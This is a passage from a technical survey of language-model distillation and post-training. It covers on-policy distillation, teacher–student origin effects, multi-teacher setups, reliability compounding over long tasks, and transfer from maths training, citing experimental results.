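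Lauffer and colleagues used a simpler scheme. The student worked for a random number of turns, up to 30, and then an expert finished the attempt. They kept only the attempts that passed the tests and trained the student on the expert's turns. This improved on plain imitation by a relative 14% for a 7-billion-parameter student and 13% for a 32-billion-parameter one. However, the scheme loses DAgger's formal guarantee because the student writes only part of each attempt. The gain is no larger than some differences between test set-ups. Their larger student resolved 40.0% of SWE-bench Verified, while a rival model scored 36.4% in their tests but 40.2% in its developers' tests.

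### The arithmetic of reliability

Even without exposure bias, a small difference in per-step reliability becomes a large one over many steps. A step might be a line of algebra or a command in a terminal. Suppose a teacher gets each step right 99.5% of the time and its student 99% of the time. If errors are independent and any error ruins the task, the chance of finishing t steps is the per-step success rate raised to the power t.

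| Steps | Teacher (99.5% per step) | Student (99% per step) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 90% |
| 50 | 78% | 61% |
| 200 | 37% | 13% |
| 500 | 8% | 0.7% |

On ten-step problems, the two models differ by five points. A benchmark with 30 such problems could easily fail to show this gap, since its standard error at a score of 90% is also about five points. On 200-step tasks, the teacher succeeds nearly three times as often as the student.

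The same arithmetic can lower the recovery ratio as tasks get longer, even if the kind of work stays the same. Suppose the student's per-step success rate was 98% before training. Training would then have raised its success rate on ten-step tasks from 82% to 90%, a recovery ratio of 65%. On 200-step tasks, the rate would have risen from 2% to 13%, a recovery ratio of 33%. Some of the gap on realistic tasks could therefore come from their length alone.

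*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calculates how long a task can be before the success rate drops below some threshold s. On the same two assumptions, that length is about ln(s)/ln(p) steps, where p is the per-step success rate. For a threshold of 50%, it is about 138 steps for the teacher and 69 for the student. When p is close to 1, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task a model can complete, so an improvement that looks trivial on a short benchmark may matter a lot on long tasks.

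Neither assumption holds exactly. Models can catch their own errors, which could narrow or widen the gap between teacher and student. Suppose the teacher repairs 80% of its errors and the student repairs 20%. The teacher's success rate over 200 steps rises from 37% to 82%, while the student's rises only from 13% to 20%. Exposure bias makes a wider gap a realistic worry, because an SFT student has had the least practice at repairing its own errors.

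Errors also cluster by task. A student might get every step right on half its tasks and 98% of steps right on the other half. Its average per-step success rate is still 99%, but it completes about 51% of 200-step tasks, compared with 13% if every step had a 99% chance of success. Compounding the average success rate over many steps can therefore greatly underestimate how many tasks a student completes.

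The per-step rate can also change during a task. Sinha and colleagues measured this with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary pairing common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The models came from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, had between 4 and 32 billion parameters, and answered without a reasoning trace.

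All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without an error. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' history, inserting wrong totals at a chosen rate. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue text in keeping with what came before, so a history full of wrong answers makes another more likely. Much larger models handled long histories well but still showed self-conditioning.

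Qwen3 models that wrote a reasoning trace before each answer did not become less accurate after earlier errors, even when every previous answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce correct answers rather than likely continuations, or that removing old traces from the history may have helped. They also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, although the two were direct competitors at the time.

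Adding numbers is much simpler than real work, and the scoring gave no credit for correcting an error. The experiment also compared models of different sizes and did not train any students. It does show that models with the same score on a single step can differ greatly in how many steps they complete, even when they have the plan and all the facts.

### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation applies DAgger's main idea to individual tokens. Thinking Machines' procedure goes like this:

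1. The student writes a response to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the response and computes the probability it would have given to each token, based on the student's text up to that point.
3. The training procedure compares the two models' probabilities for each token.
4. It raises the probability of tokens that the teacher considers more likely than the student does, and lowers the probability of the others.

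The quantity it minimises is the reverse KL divergence. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and "reverse" means that the average runs over tokens the student writes. In SFT, it runs over tokens the teacher writes. At each position,

reverse KL = average over the student's tokens of [log p_student(token) − log p_teacher(token)]

where both probabilities depend on the student's text so far. Suppose the student has written "12 × 15 =" and the two models give these invented probabilities for the next token.

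| Next token | Student | Teacher | Log of student ÷ teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 60% | 90% | −0.41 |
| 170 | 30% | 5% | +1.79 |
| 190 | 10% | 5% | +0.69 |

Averaging the last column, weighted by the student's probabilities, gives a divergence of 0.36 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). In the simplest version, the student draws one token, and training lowers that token's probability sharply if it is "170" or raises it slightly if it is "180". When the two models assign the same probabilities, the divergence is zero and nothing changes.

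The teacher scores each token based on the text before it, so it can penalise an error without penalising the wrong conclusion that follows from it. If the student writes "170, and half of that is", where 170 is the wrong total, the teacher will penalise "170" but give a high probability to "85". Thinking Machines illustrates this with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the answer is zero because the cubes melt. The student treated the question as pure arithmetic. The teacher's scores penalised the tokens that began the mistaken reasoning but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the preceding text.

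In their main experiment, Thinking Machines first trained Qwen3-8B-Base by SFT on 400,000 prompts with another model's reasoning traces, which brought it to 60% on the AIME 2024 maths competition. On-policy distillation then raised its score to 70% in about 150 training steps. They estimated that reaching 70% with more SFT would have taken about 2 million prompts if the SFT trend had continued. By that estimate, on-policy distillation needed 9 times less computation than SFT if the teacher's text already existed, and about 30 times less if the text had to be generated.

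The Qwen3 Technical Report had reported a similar advantage over reinforcement learning. The table gives the scores that Thinking Machines quotes from it. GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
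| Then on-policy distillation instead | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

In another experiment, Thinking Machines trained a base model with reinforcement learning, then used the trained model to teach a fresh copy of the original. This student reached its teacher's level in 7 to 10 times fewer training steps than its teacher had needed. It came close even when it trained repeatedly on a single maths problem. One problem can't contain much mathematics, so the student was probably learning to use abilities it already had.

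These benchmarks all use short questions. If exposure bias explains the advantage of student-written text, that advantage should grow with length, and there is some evidence that it does. On-policy distillation differs from the usual off-policy kind in who writes the text and in the direction of the KL divergence. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (Zhao, Xin and colleagues, 2026) varied the two separately for a student of 0.6 billion parameters. Using student-written text raised maths accuracy by 1.8 points on average. The gain was 3.55 points in runs that trained on up to 4,096 tokens per response, which implies almost no gain in the runs that stopped at 128 tokens. Teacher-written text could still be the more practical choice, because developers can store and reuse it.

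*SWE-OPD* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends the comparison to long coding tasks, where an attempt's history can exceed 128,000 tokens. The student was Qwen3.5-9B and the teacher was Qwen3.6-27B. The table shows the percentage of issues resolved on three versions of SWE-bench, averaged over four runs. The last two rows differ in whether the teacher scored a shortlist of likely tokens at each position or only the token the student wrote.

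| Training | Verified | Pro | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (student as released) | 57.9 | 35.9 | 43.0 |
| SFT on the teacher's attempts | 54.8 | 34.5 | 40.5 |
| On-policy, shortlist scored | 60.5 | 39.4 | 45.8 |
| On-policy, written token scored | 61.7 | 37.9 | 45.2 |

SFT on the teacher's attempts made the student worse on all three, while on-policy distillation made it better. But He and colleagues kept the teacher's failed and unfinished attempts in the SFT data, to match how they treated the student's attempts. They expect that filtering those out would narrow the difference, so the result doesn't show that on-policy distillation beats SFT as developers normally practise it. The gains of two to four points are also modest compared with those on AIME.

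### When a stronger teacher doesn't help

A higher-scoring teacher does not always produce a better student. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares two teachers for the same student, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. One teacher, JustRL-1.5B, was that same model after further reinforcement learning, and the student closed more than 80% of the gap to it. The other teacher, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled model, scored slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B but did not improve the student.

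They then made JustRL-1.5B the student. When it learned from its own earlier version, it lost everything that reinforcement learning had added. When it learned from the 7-billion-parameter model, it fell to about the same level, even though that model scored slightly higher than it did. Li, Zuo and colleagues conclude that on-policy distillation transfers a teacher's way of reasoning, whether or not that suits the student better than its own. They add that a larger model trained on the same data may have little new to teach. It also matters whether the teacher and student descend from the same base model.

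Part of the cause is the loss, which trains the student only on tokens that it writes. If the teacher gives a token a 90% probability and the student gives it 0.01%, the student will write it about once in 10,000 tries. *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (Zhang, Liao et al., 2026) shows that even when a very unlikely token is sampled, the update hardly changes its probability. Meanwhile, training suppresses the tokens that the student does write, so the student can lose its own habits without learning the teacher's.

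They traced one collapse to a trivial formatting difference of this kind, although it had looked like an inability to learn from a strong teacher. The student and teacher used different special markers to end a response. Training suppressed the student's marker, and the student never learned the teacher's, so its responses ran on and began to repeat. Giving both models the same marker prevented the collapse. For larger mismatches, both groups of researchers recommend SFT on the teacher's text first, so that the student starts out writing some of the tokens the teacher prefers.

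A teacher's advice can also become less useful as the student's text gets longer. Li, Zuo and colleagues took student responses of more than 16,000 tokens, cut them off at various points and had the teacher continue. The teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points above the student's when it took over after 1,000 tokens, but only 2 points above when it took over after 16,000. By then the student may have made mistakes that the teacher couldn't repair either, which in DAgger's terms would mean that u was large. Training on responses of up to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens worked best, and runs with limits of 10,000 and 15,000 became unstable late in training.

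Li, Zuo and colleagues therefore doubt that on-policy distillation will extend cleanly to long tasks. But the gains that He and colleagues found on much longer histories suggest that the limit isn't a fixed number of tokens. One possible reason is that an agent keeps receiving new information from test results and files, which gives the teacher something reliable to work from. Nobody has tested that explanation directly, and the two experiments also used very different models.

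### Agreement with a student that has collapsed

Developers often monitor distillation by tracking how closely the student's and teacher's predictions match on the student's text. In the successful runs of Li, Zuo and colleagues, the overlap between the models' 16 most likely tokens rose from 72% to 91%. Thinking Machines calls reverse KL, one such measure, "unhackable", arguing that a low value always means the teacher assigns high probability to the student's behaviour.

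Several papers from 2026 show how a student can reach a low divergence from its teacher while producing nonsense. *Mismatch Matters* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a student that kept repeating the sentence "You are a helpful assistant." After enough repetitions, any language model will predict another one, so the teacher's most likely next token matched the student's 100% of the time, and the median divergence fell to 0.0004 nats. Yu and colleagues call this degenerate agreement. On a fixed set of maths problems, the share of responses with such loops rose from 16.8% before training to 48.4% after it. When given text that was already looping, the teacher continued the loop in 93% of cases.

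In an invented example, a student writes 200 ordinary tokens with a divergence of 0.1 nats each, then falls into a loop and writes 8,000 repeated tokens at 0.0004 nats each. The average divergence over the response drops from 0.1 to about 0.003 nats, some 35 times lower, although the student's reasoning is no better. Thinking Machines' procedure also scores each token only for its immediate effect, so the token that starts a loop gets no extra penalty for the thousands that follow.

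*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares a successful run with a collapsed one, and the training loss settled smoothly in both. The successful student improved from 20.9% to 37.1% on three years of AIME problems, closing 88% of the gap to its teacher's 39.3%. In the collapsed run, 99.4% of the student's responses hit the length limit and 38% contained severe repetition. The teacher's own responses almost never hit the limit and never contained such repetition. Yet even before training, that teacher scored the student's long, repetitive responses higher than its better ones. A model that writes well can therefore be unreliable at scoring another model's text. Excluding responses that hit the limit from training reduced the damage and raised average accuracy by about 3 points.

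The collapsed student's score rose from 0.2% to 5.4%, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. The problem can also take forms other than loops. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a student that kept checking its work after reaching a valid answer, while the teacher still gave the extra tokens a high probability. *AuXSpec* (2026) reports degenerate agreement in another domain, the writing of formal specifications for programs.

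Even in the successful run, distillation seems mainly to have made the student more reliable at problems that it could already solve occasionally. That is still valuable on long tasks, where reliability at each step matters so much. Cui and colleagues looked for problems that the student could solve only after distillation and, after checking the solutions by hand, found none. They gave both versions 256 attempts at each problem, and gave the original student up to 1,024 on any that only the trained student had solved. The original student solved 73 problems at least once, and the trained one 65, but this difference means little because the extra attempts favoured the original student.

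### Why matching tokens is weak evidence of a shared capability

Most tokens in a response are easy to predict because they complete a word, close a bracket or copy a variable name, and almost any competent model will agree on them. Two models that agree on 99% of the tokens in a 10,000-token response still disagree on 100, and one of those might determine which file gets edited. Yu and colleagues found that a student learns least from the tokens where it already matches its teacher most closely. Training on the best-matched 60% of positions raised a student's maths score only from 6.9% to 7.2%, while training on the worst-matched 20% raised it to 14.6%.

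Some of the agreement between student and teacher may have nothing to do with capability. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization*, worked with students and teachers that divide text into tokens differently. When they trained a student to match its teacher's probabilities on tokens containing only spaces or tabs, the share of its programs that passed the tests fell from 49% to 9%. The student was copying how the teacher's vocabulary splits white space.

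The divergence between two models over a whole response is the sum of their divergences at each token. At 0.01 nats per token, the total is 1 nat for a 100-token answer and 100 nats for a 10,000-token one. Two models that give nearly the same short answers can therefore behave very differently over a day's work.

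## Why a teacher from another model family transfers less

How much a student learns depends on how closely it is related to its teacher, as well as on how good the teacher is. Two models are same-origin if they descend from the same trained model, and cross-origin if they descend from different ones, even if both come from the same company. In a same-origin pair, the teacher is usually a copy of the student that went through more reinforcement learning. Same-origin teachers have tended to pass on abilities well beyond the training questions. Cross-origin teachers, including stronger ones, have often improved the student mainly on questions like those it trained on, which are also the questions a developer is most likely to test.

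### Learning from English maths problems

*Every Coin Has Two Sides*, by Li, Kong and colleagues, compares the two kinds of teacher directly. They trained students on English maths problems by on-policy distillation, then tested them on Chinese maths, on long problems made by chaining short ones together, on programming and on science. In the main comparison, they trained two students that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, each with both kinds of teacher.

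| Student | Same-origin teacher | Cross-origin teacher |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model | JustRL-1.5B | Polaris-7B |
| DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model | Polaris-7B | Light-R1-14B |

Most of these results appear only as curves, but exact scores are available for another same-origin teacher, Nemotron-1.5B. NVIDIA made it by training the smaller student with long reinforcement learning in several domains. The table shows the student's accuracy, in percent, on five maths tests when Nemotron-1.5B was its only teacher. In one run the student trained on English maths problems, and in the other on science questions and instruction-following tasks, with no maths problems.

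| Maths test | Student before | Trained on maths | Trained on science and instructions | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeyondAIME | 9.6 | 17.4 | 15.9 | 17.6 |
| OlymMATH easy, in English | 14.2 | 26.5 | 25.3 | 29.2 |
| OlymMATH easy, in Chinese | 11.2 | 17.0 | 15.7 | 16.6 |
| OlymMATH hard | 3.2 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 5.6 |
| AIME 2024 problems chained in pairs | 6.0 | 13.6 | 13.8 | 14.3 |
| Average | 8.8 | 15.8 | 14.9 | 16.7 |

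Training on English maths closed 89% of the average gap to the teacher, and the student did as well on Chinese and chained problems as on ordinary English ones. Training without any maths still closed 77% of the gap. JustRL-1.5B, the teacher that is stronger at maths, had a similar effect. When it taught the student only science and instruction following, the student's maths average rose to 17.5%, compared with 19.3% for JustRL itself. For JustRL teaching maths, Li, Kong and colleagues list the same five scores for student and teacher, which looks like a copying error, so the Nemotron runs are more reliable evidence.

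Students learned much less from teachers from another model family. Light-R1-14B scores clearly higher than Polaris-7B, yet the 7-billion-parameter student learned far less from it and hardly improved on chained problems. That student reached 49.7% on AIME 2026, below Polaris-7B's own 62.5%. The smaller student, taught by Polaris-7B, reached only 30.1% on the same test.

The subject of the training questions also mattered more for cross-origin pairs. Students with a same-origin teacher reached similar programming scores whether they trained on maths or code, while students with a cross-origin teacher consistently scored higher on programming after training on code. Still, cross-origin transfer was sometimes fairly broad. An 8-billion-parameter student of Qwen3-32B improved clearly on Chinese and chained maths, though barely at programming.

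To look for the cause, Li, Kong and colleagues compared each student's 16 most likely next tokens with its teacher's. Same-origin pairs shared more of these tokens at the start, and the overlap grew during training, while for cross-origin pairs it stayed flat or fell. They interpret this to mean that a same-origin student comes to resemble its teacher in general, while a cross-origin student learns to match its teacher only on the kind of text it trains on. That would explain good scores on familiar problems and poor ones elsewhere. But all of these tests have short, checkable answers, and none involves tools or work as an agent, so they don't show whether same-origin students also stay close to their teachers on realistic tasks.

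### Unsolved problems and inherited weaknesses

If a student learns its teacher's general way of working, it shouldn't matter much whether the teacher can solve the training problems. To test this, Li, Kong and colleagues had each teacher attempt every problem four times. They made one set of 25,000 problems that the teacher solved every time, another that it never solved, and a third chosen at random. Students trained on the three sets reached nearly the same accuracy. Even training on grade-school word problems produced more than 80% of the improvement from the usual mix.

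"Never solved" here means that the teacher failed all four attempts. A teacher that solves a problem one time in five would do that 41% of the time, so the hard set probably includes problems the teacher can sometimes solve. The result is also less surprising given that the teacher only scores the student's tokens and doesn't provide solutions to copy. It can give a high score to a sensible next step even in a problem it would fail to finish.

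The same process can also pass on weaknesses. JustRL-1.5B is worse at science than the student it taught, and the student's score on the GPQA-Diamond science questions fell below its starting point, whether the training questions were about science or maths. A developer who used this teacher to improve a student's maths, and tested only maths, would see the improvement but not the decline in science.

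### Several teachers for one student

Training one model by reinforcement learning in every domain at once tends to trade some abilities off against others. Many developers now use multi-teacher distillation instead, training a specialist in each domain and distilling all of them into one student. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 among the models whose developers have adopted it. In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) start the student and all its teachers from the same fine-tuned model. The student answers questions from every domain, and the teacher for each question's domain scores the tokens in the student's answer.

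The teachers and the student therefore have the same origin by design. Ma and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model, and compared it with other ways of combining the same skills. Their scores imply the following recovery ratios, measured against the specialist in each domain.

| Method | Maths | Following instructions | Fixing software bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
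| SFT on the teachers' responses | 81% | 101% | 65% |
| Reinforcement learning in all domains at once | 89% | 91% | 84% |
| Multi-teacher on-policy distillation | 91% | 95% | 95% |

The SFT student matched its teacher at following instructions but closed only 65% of the gap in bug fixing, the longest of the three tasks. Its teachers shared its origin, so a shared origin does not remove the problem of learning only from another model's text. The exact ratios are uncertain because each model attempted each bug once, and the difference between 65% and 95% is the difference between resolving 45.8% and 50.4% of the bugs. Ma and colleagues also report that the 309-billion-parameter MiMo-V2-Flash matched or beat its teachers on five of seven benchmarks and was 0.8 and 2.2 points behind on the other two.

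If a same-origin teacher influences the student in every domain, the maths and science teachers each affect both subjects, even when every question goes to the right specialist. Li, Kong and colleagues found this when they combined JustRL-1.5B with Nemotron-1.5B, which is weaker at maths and much stronger at science and following instructions. They varied each teacher's share of a fixed number of questions and saw what they call a seesaw. The student's score in each domain moved towards that of the teacher with the larger share, whatever subject that teacher had been assigned.

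The clearest case came from a test in which the teachers taught the "wrong" subjects, Nemotron maths and JustRL science and instruction following. With equal shares, the student averaged 15.8% on the maths tests. When JustRL taught everything, leaving no maths questions, the average rose to 17.5%. In another run, the cross-origin Light-R1-14B taught maths and the same-origin Polaris-7B taught science. Giving the student more maths questions made it worse at maths, because they displaced questions scored by Polaris-7B, the teacher it could learn from.

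A teacher's share of training is better measured in tokens than in questions. *Open-MOPD* (2026) points out that training adds up the loss over tokens, so a domain with longer responses has more influence. If a maths response averages 10,000 tokens and a chat response 500, an equal number of questions gives maths about 95% of the tokens. The stopping point also matters. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that when NVIDIA built Nemotron 3.5 Super, some benchmark scores peaked within a few steps of multi-teacher distillation and then declined. A developer has to choose the mix of questions and the stopping point using a set of tests, and abilities outside that set may get worse as others improve.

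### When training on ordinary chat lowers maths scores

SFT on another model's text can harm a student's performance even when the text is unrelated to the test. In experiments published in May 2026, researchers trained students on other models' answers to Alpaca, a collection of everyday chat requests. The students included Qwen3 models of up to 235 billion parameters, two Llama models and DeepSeek-V3.1. The researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. They then gave each student 200 problems from each of four tests.

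The students mostly kept their scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, and on IFEval, which checks whether a response obeys instructions such as a word limit. But some did much worse on MATH-500 and a set of olympiad problems. The losses varied a lot between pairs of models, and within MATH-500 they were larger on harder problems. The MMLU answers were a single token, while the maths problems usually needed long working. Removing the few simple maths questions from the chat data made no difference.

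One of the four explanations the researchers considered was that the students were imitating a less capable teacher. That probably accounts for part of the loss, since Llama models made poor teachers and are bad at maths. But Qwen students also got worse after training on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are much stronger models. A line fitted across all the pairs predicted substantial harm even from a teacher as good as its student.

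They also asked whether the harm came from training on text to which the student assigned low probability, which could push its parameters in erratic directions. The text's probability was only weakly related to the harm. The student assigned lower probability to lists of three-digit numbers written by the teacher than to the teacher's chat answers, yet training on the lists did much less damage.

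A third possibility was that SFT had in effect added random noise to the model, which should harm it in all circumstances. The researchers tested this by training students on two kinds of data, each with its own label in the prompt. The students then did badly at maths under one label and normally under the other, whereas general damage to the parameters would have hurt them under both.

The remaining explanation, which they favour, is that the student had taken on a style of reasoning it wasn't good at using. Qwen models normally use headings and typeset formulas in maths, and often in chat answers too. After training on chat answers from Llama 3.1 8B, which seldom uses such formatting, the Qwen models stopped using it in maths as well. Reinforcement learning had presumably trained them to solve problems in their own style, so changing that style could make them less accurate even if they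 still knew the mathematics.

The best evidence for this is how easily the ability came back. The researchers gave students trained on Llama's answers a little more SFT on chat answers that the same students had written before any of this training. Like Llama's answers, these were not maths solutions, but training on them usually restored most of the lost performance quickly. A few everyday chat examples can't teach olympiad maths, so the students must still have had the ability.

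Other results support this explanation to varying degrees. Starting a Qwen student's solution with some text from an earlier version of the model helped it recover. Qwen3 models lost less when they trained on answers without reasoning traces but used traces in the test, presumably because training had not changed the style of their traces. Students trained on their own answers rewritten in the voice of a pirate lost little ability in maths, so an odd style is not harmful in itself if the text comes from the student. In another test, the training prompts included examples of the teacher's answers, so that the student would associate the new style with those prompts. This protected Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek-V3.1 fairly well but did much less for Llama 70B and the smallest Qwen.

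Recovery was not always complete. Allowing up to 64 attempts per problem narrowed the gap to the original model without closing it, though researchers dispute how to interpret this method. Reinforcement learning did not restore performance consistently. With full-parameter training instead of LoRA, the Qwen students recovered fully after SFT on their own text, but Llama 70B did not. Some of the loss may therefore be real damage, at least in some models.

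"Style" is also a broad term that includes answer length. Alpaca requests mostly call for short answers, so a student trained on them may learn to write out less of its working. That would lower its scores on hard maths but not on MMLU, and a little SFT on the student's own longer answers would reverse the loss. Comparing teachers whose answers are equally long would help separate the effect of length from that of other aspects of style. The recovery experiments used only one weak teacher, Llama 3.1 8B, and a strong one might have given different results.

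Other work explains the losses from SFT more generally. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, in *RL's Razor*, find that forgetting depends on how far training moves a model's predictions on the new task from where they started. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, find that a smaller learning rate, which makes each update smaller, avoids much of the loss. Both findings fit the style explanation, since text from an unrelated model gives the student further to move and large updates move it faster. They also raise the possibility that gentler training would have prevented much of the harm. However, the pirate experiment suggests that the direction of the change matters as well as its size.

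The maths skills that students seemed to lose in the experiments by Kajitsuka and colleagues may also be recoverable. If so, a little SFT on the students' own earlier answers should restore them, and testing this would take little compute. The test would also be worth running on realistic tasks, because long tasks depend on long reasoning and so may show the greatest loss. A quick check with MMLU and IFEval would not detect that loss.

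### Is origin itself the cause?

Models with a common ancestor usually also share a tokenizer and pre-training text, and they tend to reason in a similar style. In *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026), a teacher with the same origin as its student kept assigning high probability to the student's text throughout training, whereas models from different families were mismatched before training began. Any of these shared features could explain the difference.

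Differences between tokenisers, the programs that divide text into tokens, are unlikely to explain these results, although they can cause trouble. Every model that Li, Kong and colleagues used descends from some version of Qwen. Ma and colleagues stayed within the Qwen3 family when they replaced their same-origin teacher, a 30-billion-parameter maths model, with the much stronger Qwen3-235B-A22B. Before distillation, the student scored 45.4% on AIME 2025 and 54.5% on AIME 2026. With the same-origin teacher, its scores rose to 51.5% and 65.3%. With the stronger teacher, its 2025 score was almost unchanged at 45.6% and its 2026 score fell to 51.6%. Training with a second version of the loss worked well with the same-origin teacher but collapsed with the stronger one, leaving the student below 1% on both tests.

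Teacher size is harder to rule out as an explanation. In that experiment, and in the main comparisons by Li, Kong and colleagues, the cross-origin teacher was larger than the student, while the same-origin teacher was the same size. Small students sometimes learn badly from large teachers for reasons unrelated to origin. A cleaner test would use two teachers of equal size and skill, one same-origin and one cross-origin.

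There is better evidence that style matters on its own. Li, Zuo and colleagues tested two teachers on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. Both teachers were 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models with broadly similar scores. One was the released version, and the other had gone straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, which they expected to leave it closer to the student's way of reasoning. The second teacher's likely tokens overlapped more with the student's at the start, and the student learned more from it. The student also learned more from the released version if it first did SFT on 200,000 of that teacher's responses. In another experiment, changing only the wording of the maths prompts to match the wording used by the teacher's developers improved the results.

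Wu, Han and Cai (2026), in *Lightning OPD 2.0*, tried to remove the effect of style from the teacher's scores. If a teacher gives the word "Therefore" a lower probability than the student does on every problem, that difference recurs across unrelated responses and carries little information about any particular solution. A difference over one step of one proof doesn't recur. They estimated the recurring part from other responses and subtracted it before training. When the teacher had not generated the student's SFT data, this raised average maths scores by 3.1 points for one student and 1.0 for another, and programming scores by 1.4 points for both. The tokenisers were compatible, so a mismatch between them can't explain the gains. But the gains are small, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the recurring difference is only a rough proxy for style. If a teacher gives "wait" a higher probability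 because checking helps, the subtraction would remove some of that useful signal too.

NVIDIA's experience suggests that differences in SFT data can create a mismatch between teacher and student even within one company. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model built with multi-teacher distillation. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Lambert reads a passage from that report in which NVIDIA reports that teachers from substantially different training pipelines combined poorly. NVIDIA hypothesizes that models trained on different SFT data learn to reason differently, so the student's text becomes unfamiliar to the teacher. The problem arose because teams were developing the teachers and the student in parallel.

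Students do sometimes learn from a teacher of a different origin. Li, Zuo and colleagues found that DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student, which had learned nothing from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, learned a good deal from Skywork-OR1-Math-7B. The Skywork model is the same 7-billion-parameter model after more reinforcement learning, which gave it new abilities without making it more closely related to the student. They showed gains only on maths, so the student may not have gained as broadly as it would have from a same-origin teacher.

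These results suggest that a shared origin helps mainly because it makes the student's text familiar to the teacher, and that developers can achieve some of this in other ways. Familiarity less clearly explains why transfer from a same-origin teacher extends to a broad range of tasks, because the experiments on style tested only maths and programming. Most of the distillation experiments also used students of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and a larger student may adapt to an unfamiliar teacher more easily.

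### The best teacher is often not the strongest model

Open-model developers have run into the same problem. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert says that two leading open projects, OpenThoughts and Olmo, have had great difficulty updating their SFT recipes to use the strongest models as teachers, and that the best teacher is often a smaller, unexpected one. Lambert worked on Olmo, but he gives no figures here. The difficulty could also have a more mundane explanation than style, because a team tunes its filters, response lengths and learning rate around its existing teacher, which puts a new one at a disadvantage.

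A developer can check some of this before committing to a teacher by measuring its divergence from the student. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, the average divergence at the start was about 0.04 nats per token for the same-origin teacher and 0.19 for the stronger teacher that failed. Low divergence is not enough, though, since an exact copy of the student would have zero divergence and nothing to teach. Short trial runs with several candidates would be more informative, provided the tests include work unlike the training questions, because a cross-origin teacher may look nearly as good as a same-origin one on familiar problems.

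## How far training on maths and puzzles carries to other reasoning tasks

Developers without a suitable same-origin teacher usually choose between RLVR and SFT on a stronger model's solutions. With either method, they train mostly on maths, code and puzzles, because a program can check the answers. The model may improve only at those tasks, or it may also get better at science exams or planning problems. These also have checkable answers, so they are an easier test of transfer than open-ended writing or a week-long project.

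### SFT and reinforcement learning on the same problems

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li et al., 2025) used three groups of four benchmarks to test more than 20 open-weight models that did well at maths. The maths group was AIME 2024, AIME 2025, MATH-500 and OlympiadBench. The "other reasoning" group covered science (GPQA-Diamond), programming (LiveCodeBench), planning (ACPBench) and healthcare exams (HeadQA). The "non-reasoning" group covered questions about a passage (CoQA), common sense about time (MC-TACO), following instructions (IFEval) and spotting false statements (HaluEval).

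They summarise each model with a transferability index, which compares its gain in one of the other groups with its gain in maths:

relative gain on a test = (score after training − score before) / score before

transferability index = 100 × (average relative gain in the other group) / (average relative gain in maths)

An index above zero means the other group improved along with maths, and an index of 100 means the group improved by the same proportion as maths.

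Huan and colleagues list the index for 15 of the models. All nine SFT models had a negative index for non-reasoning tasks, while five of the six reinforcement learning models had a positive one. The two methods differed much less on other reasoning tasks, where eight of the nine SFT models had a positive index. One of them, OpenThinker3-7B, had an index of 25.9, compared with 10.0 for SimpleRL-7B, a reinforcement learning model of the same size.

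The survey can't isolate the effect of the training method, because the models also had different starting points. The reinforcement learning models all started from base models, whereas seven of the nine SFT models started from models already trained to follow instructions, so their scores on a test like IFEval had further to fall. Some of the training data also went beyond maths. OpenThinker3-7B's included code, for instance, so any gain it made in programming isn't transfer from maths.

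Huan and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment in which they trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same 47,000 maths problems. They trained one by SFT on solutions from Qwen3-32B, keeping only those with correct final answers, and the other by reinforcement learning, with correctness as the only reward.

| Test | Base model | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
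| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH-500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 25.0 | 33.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
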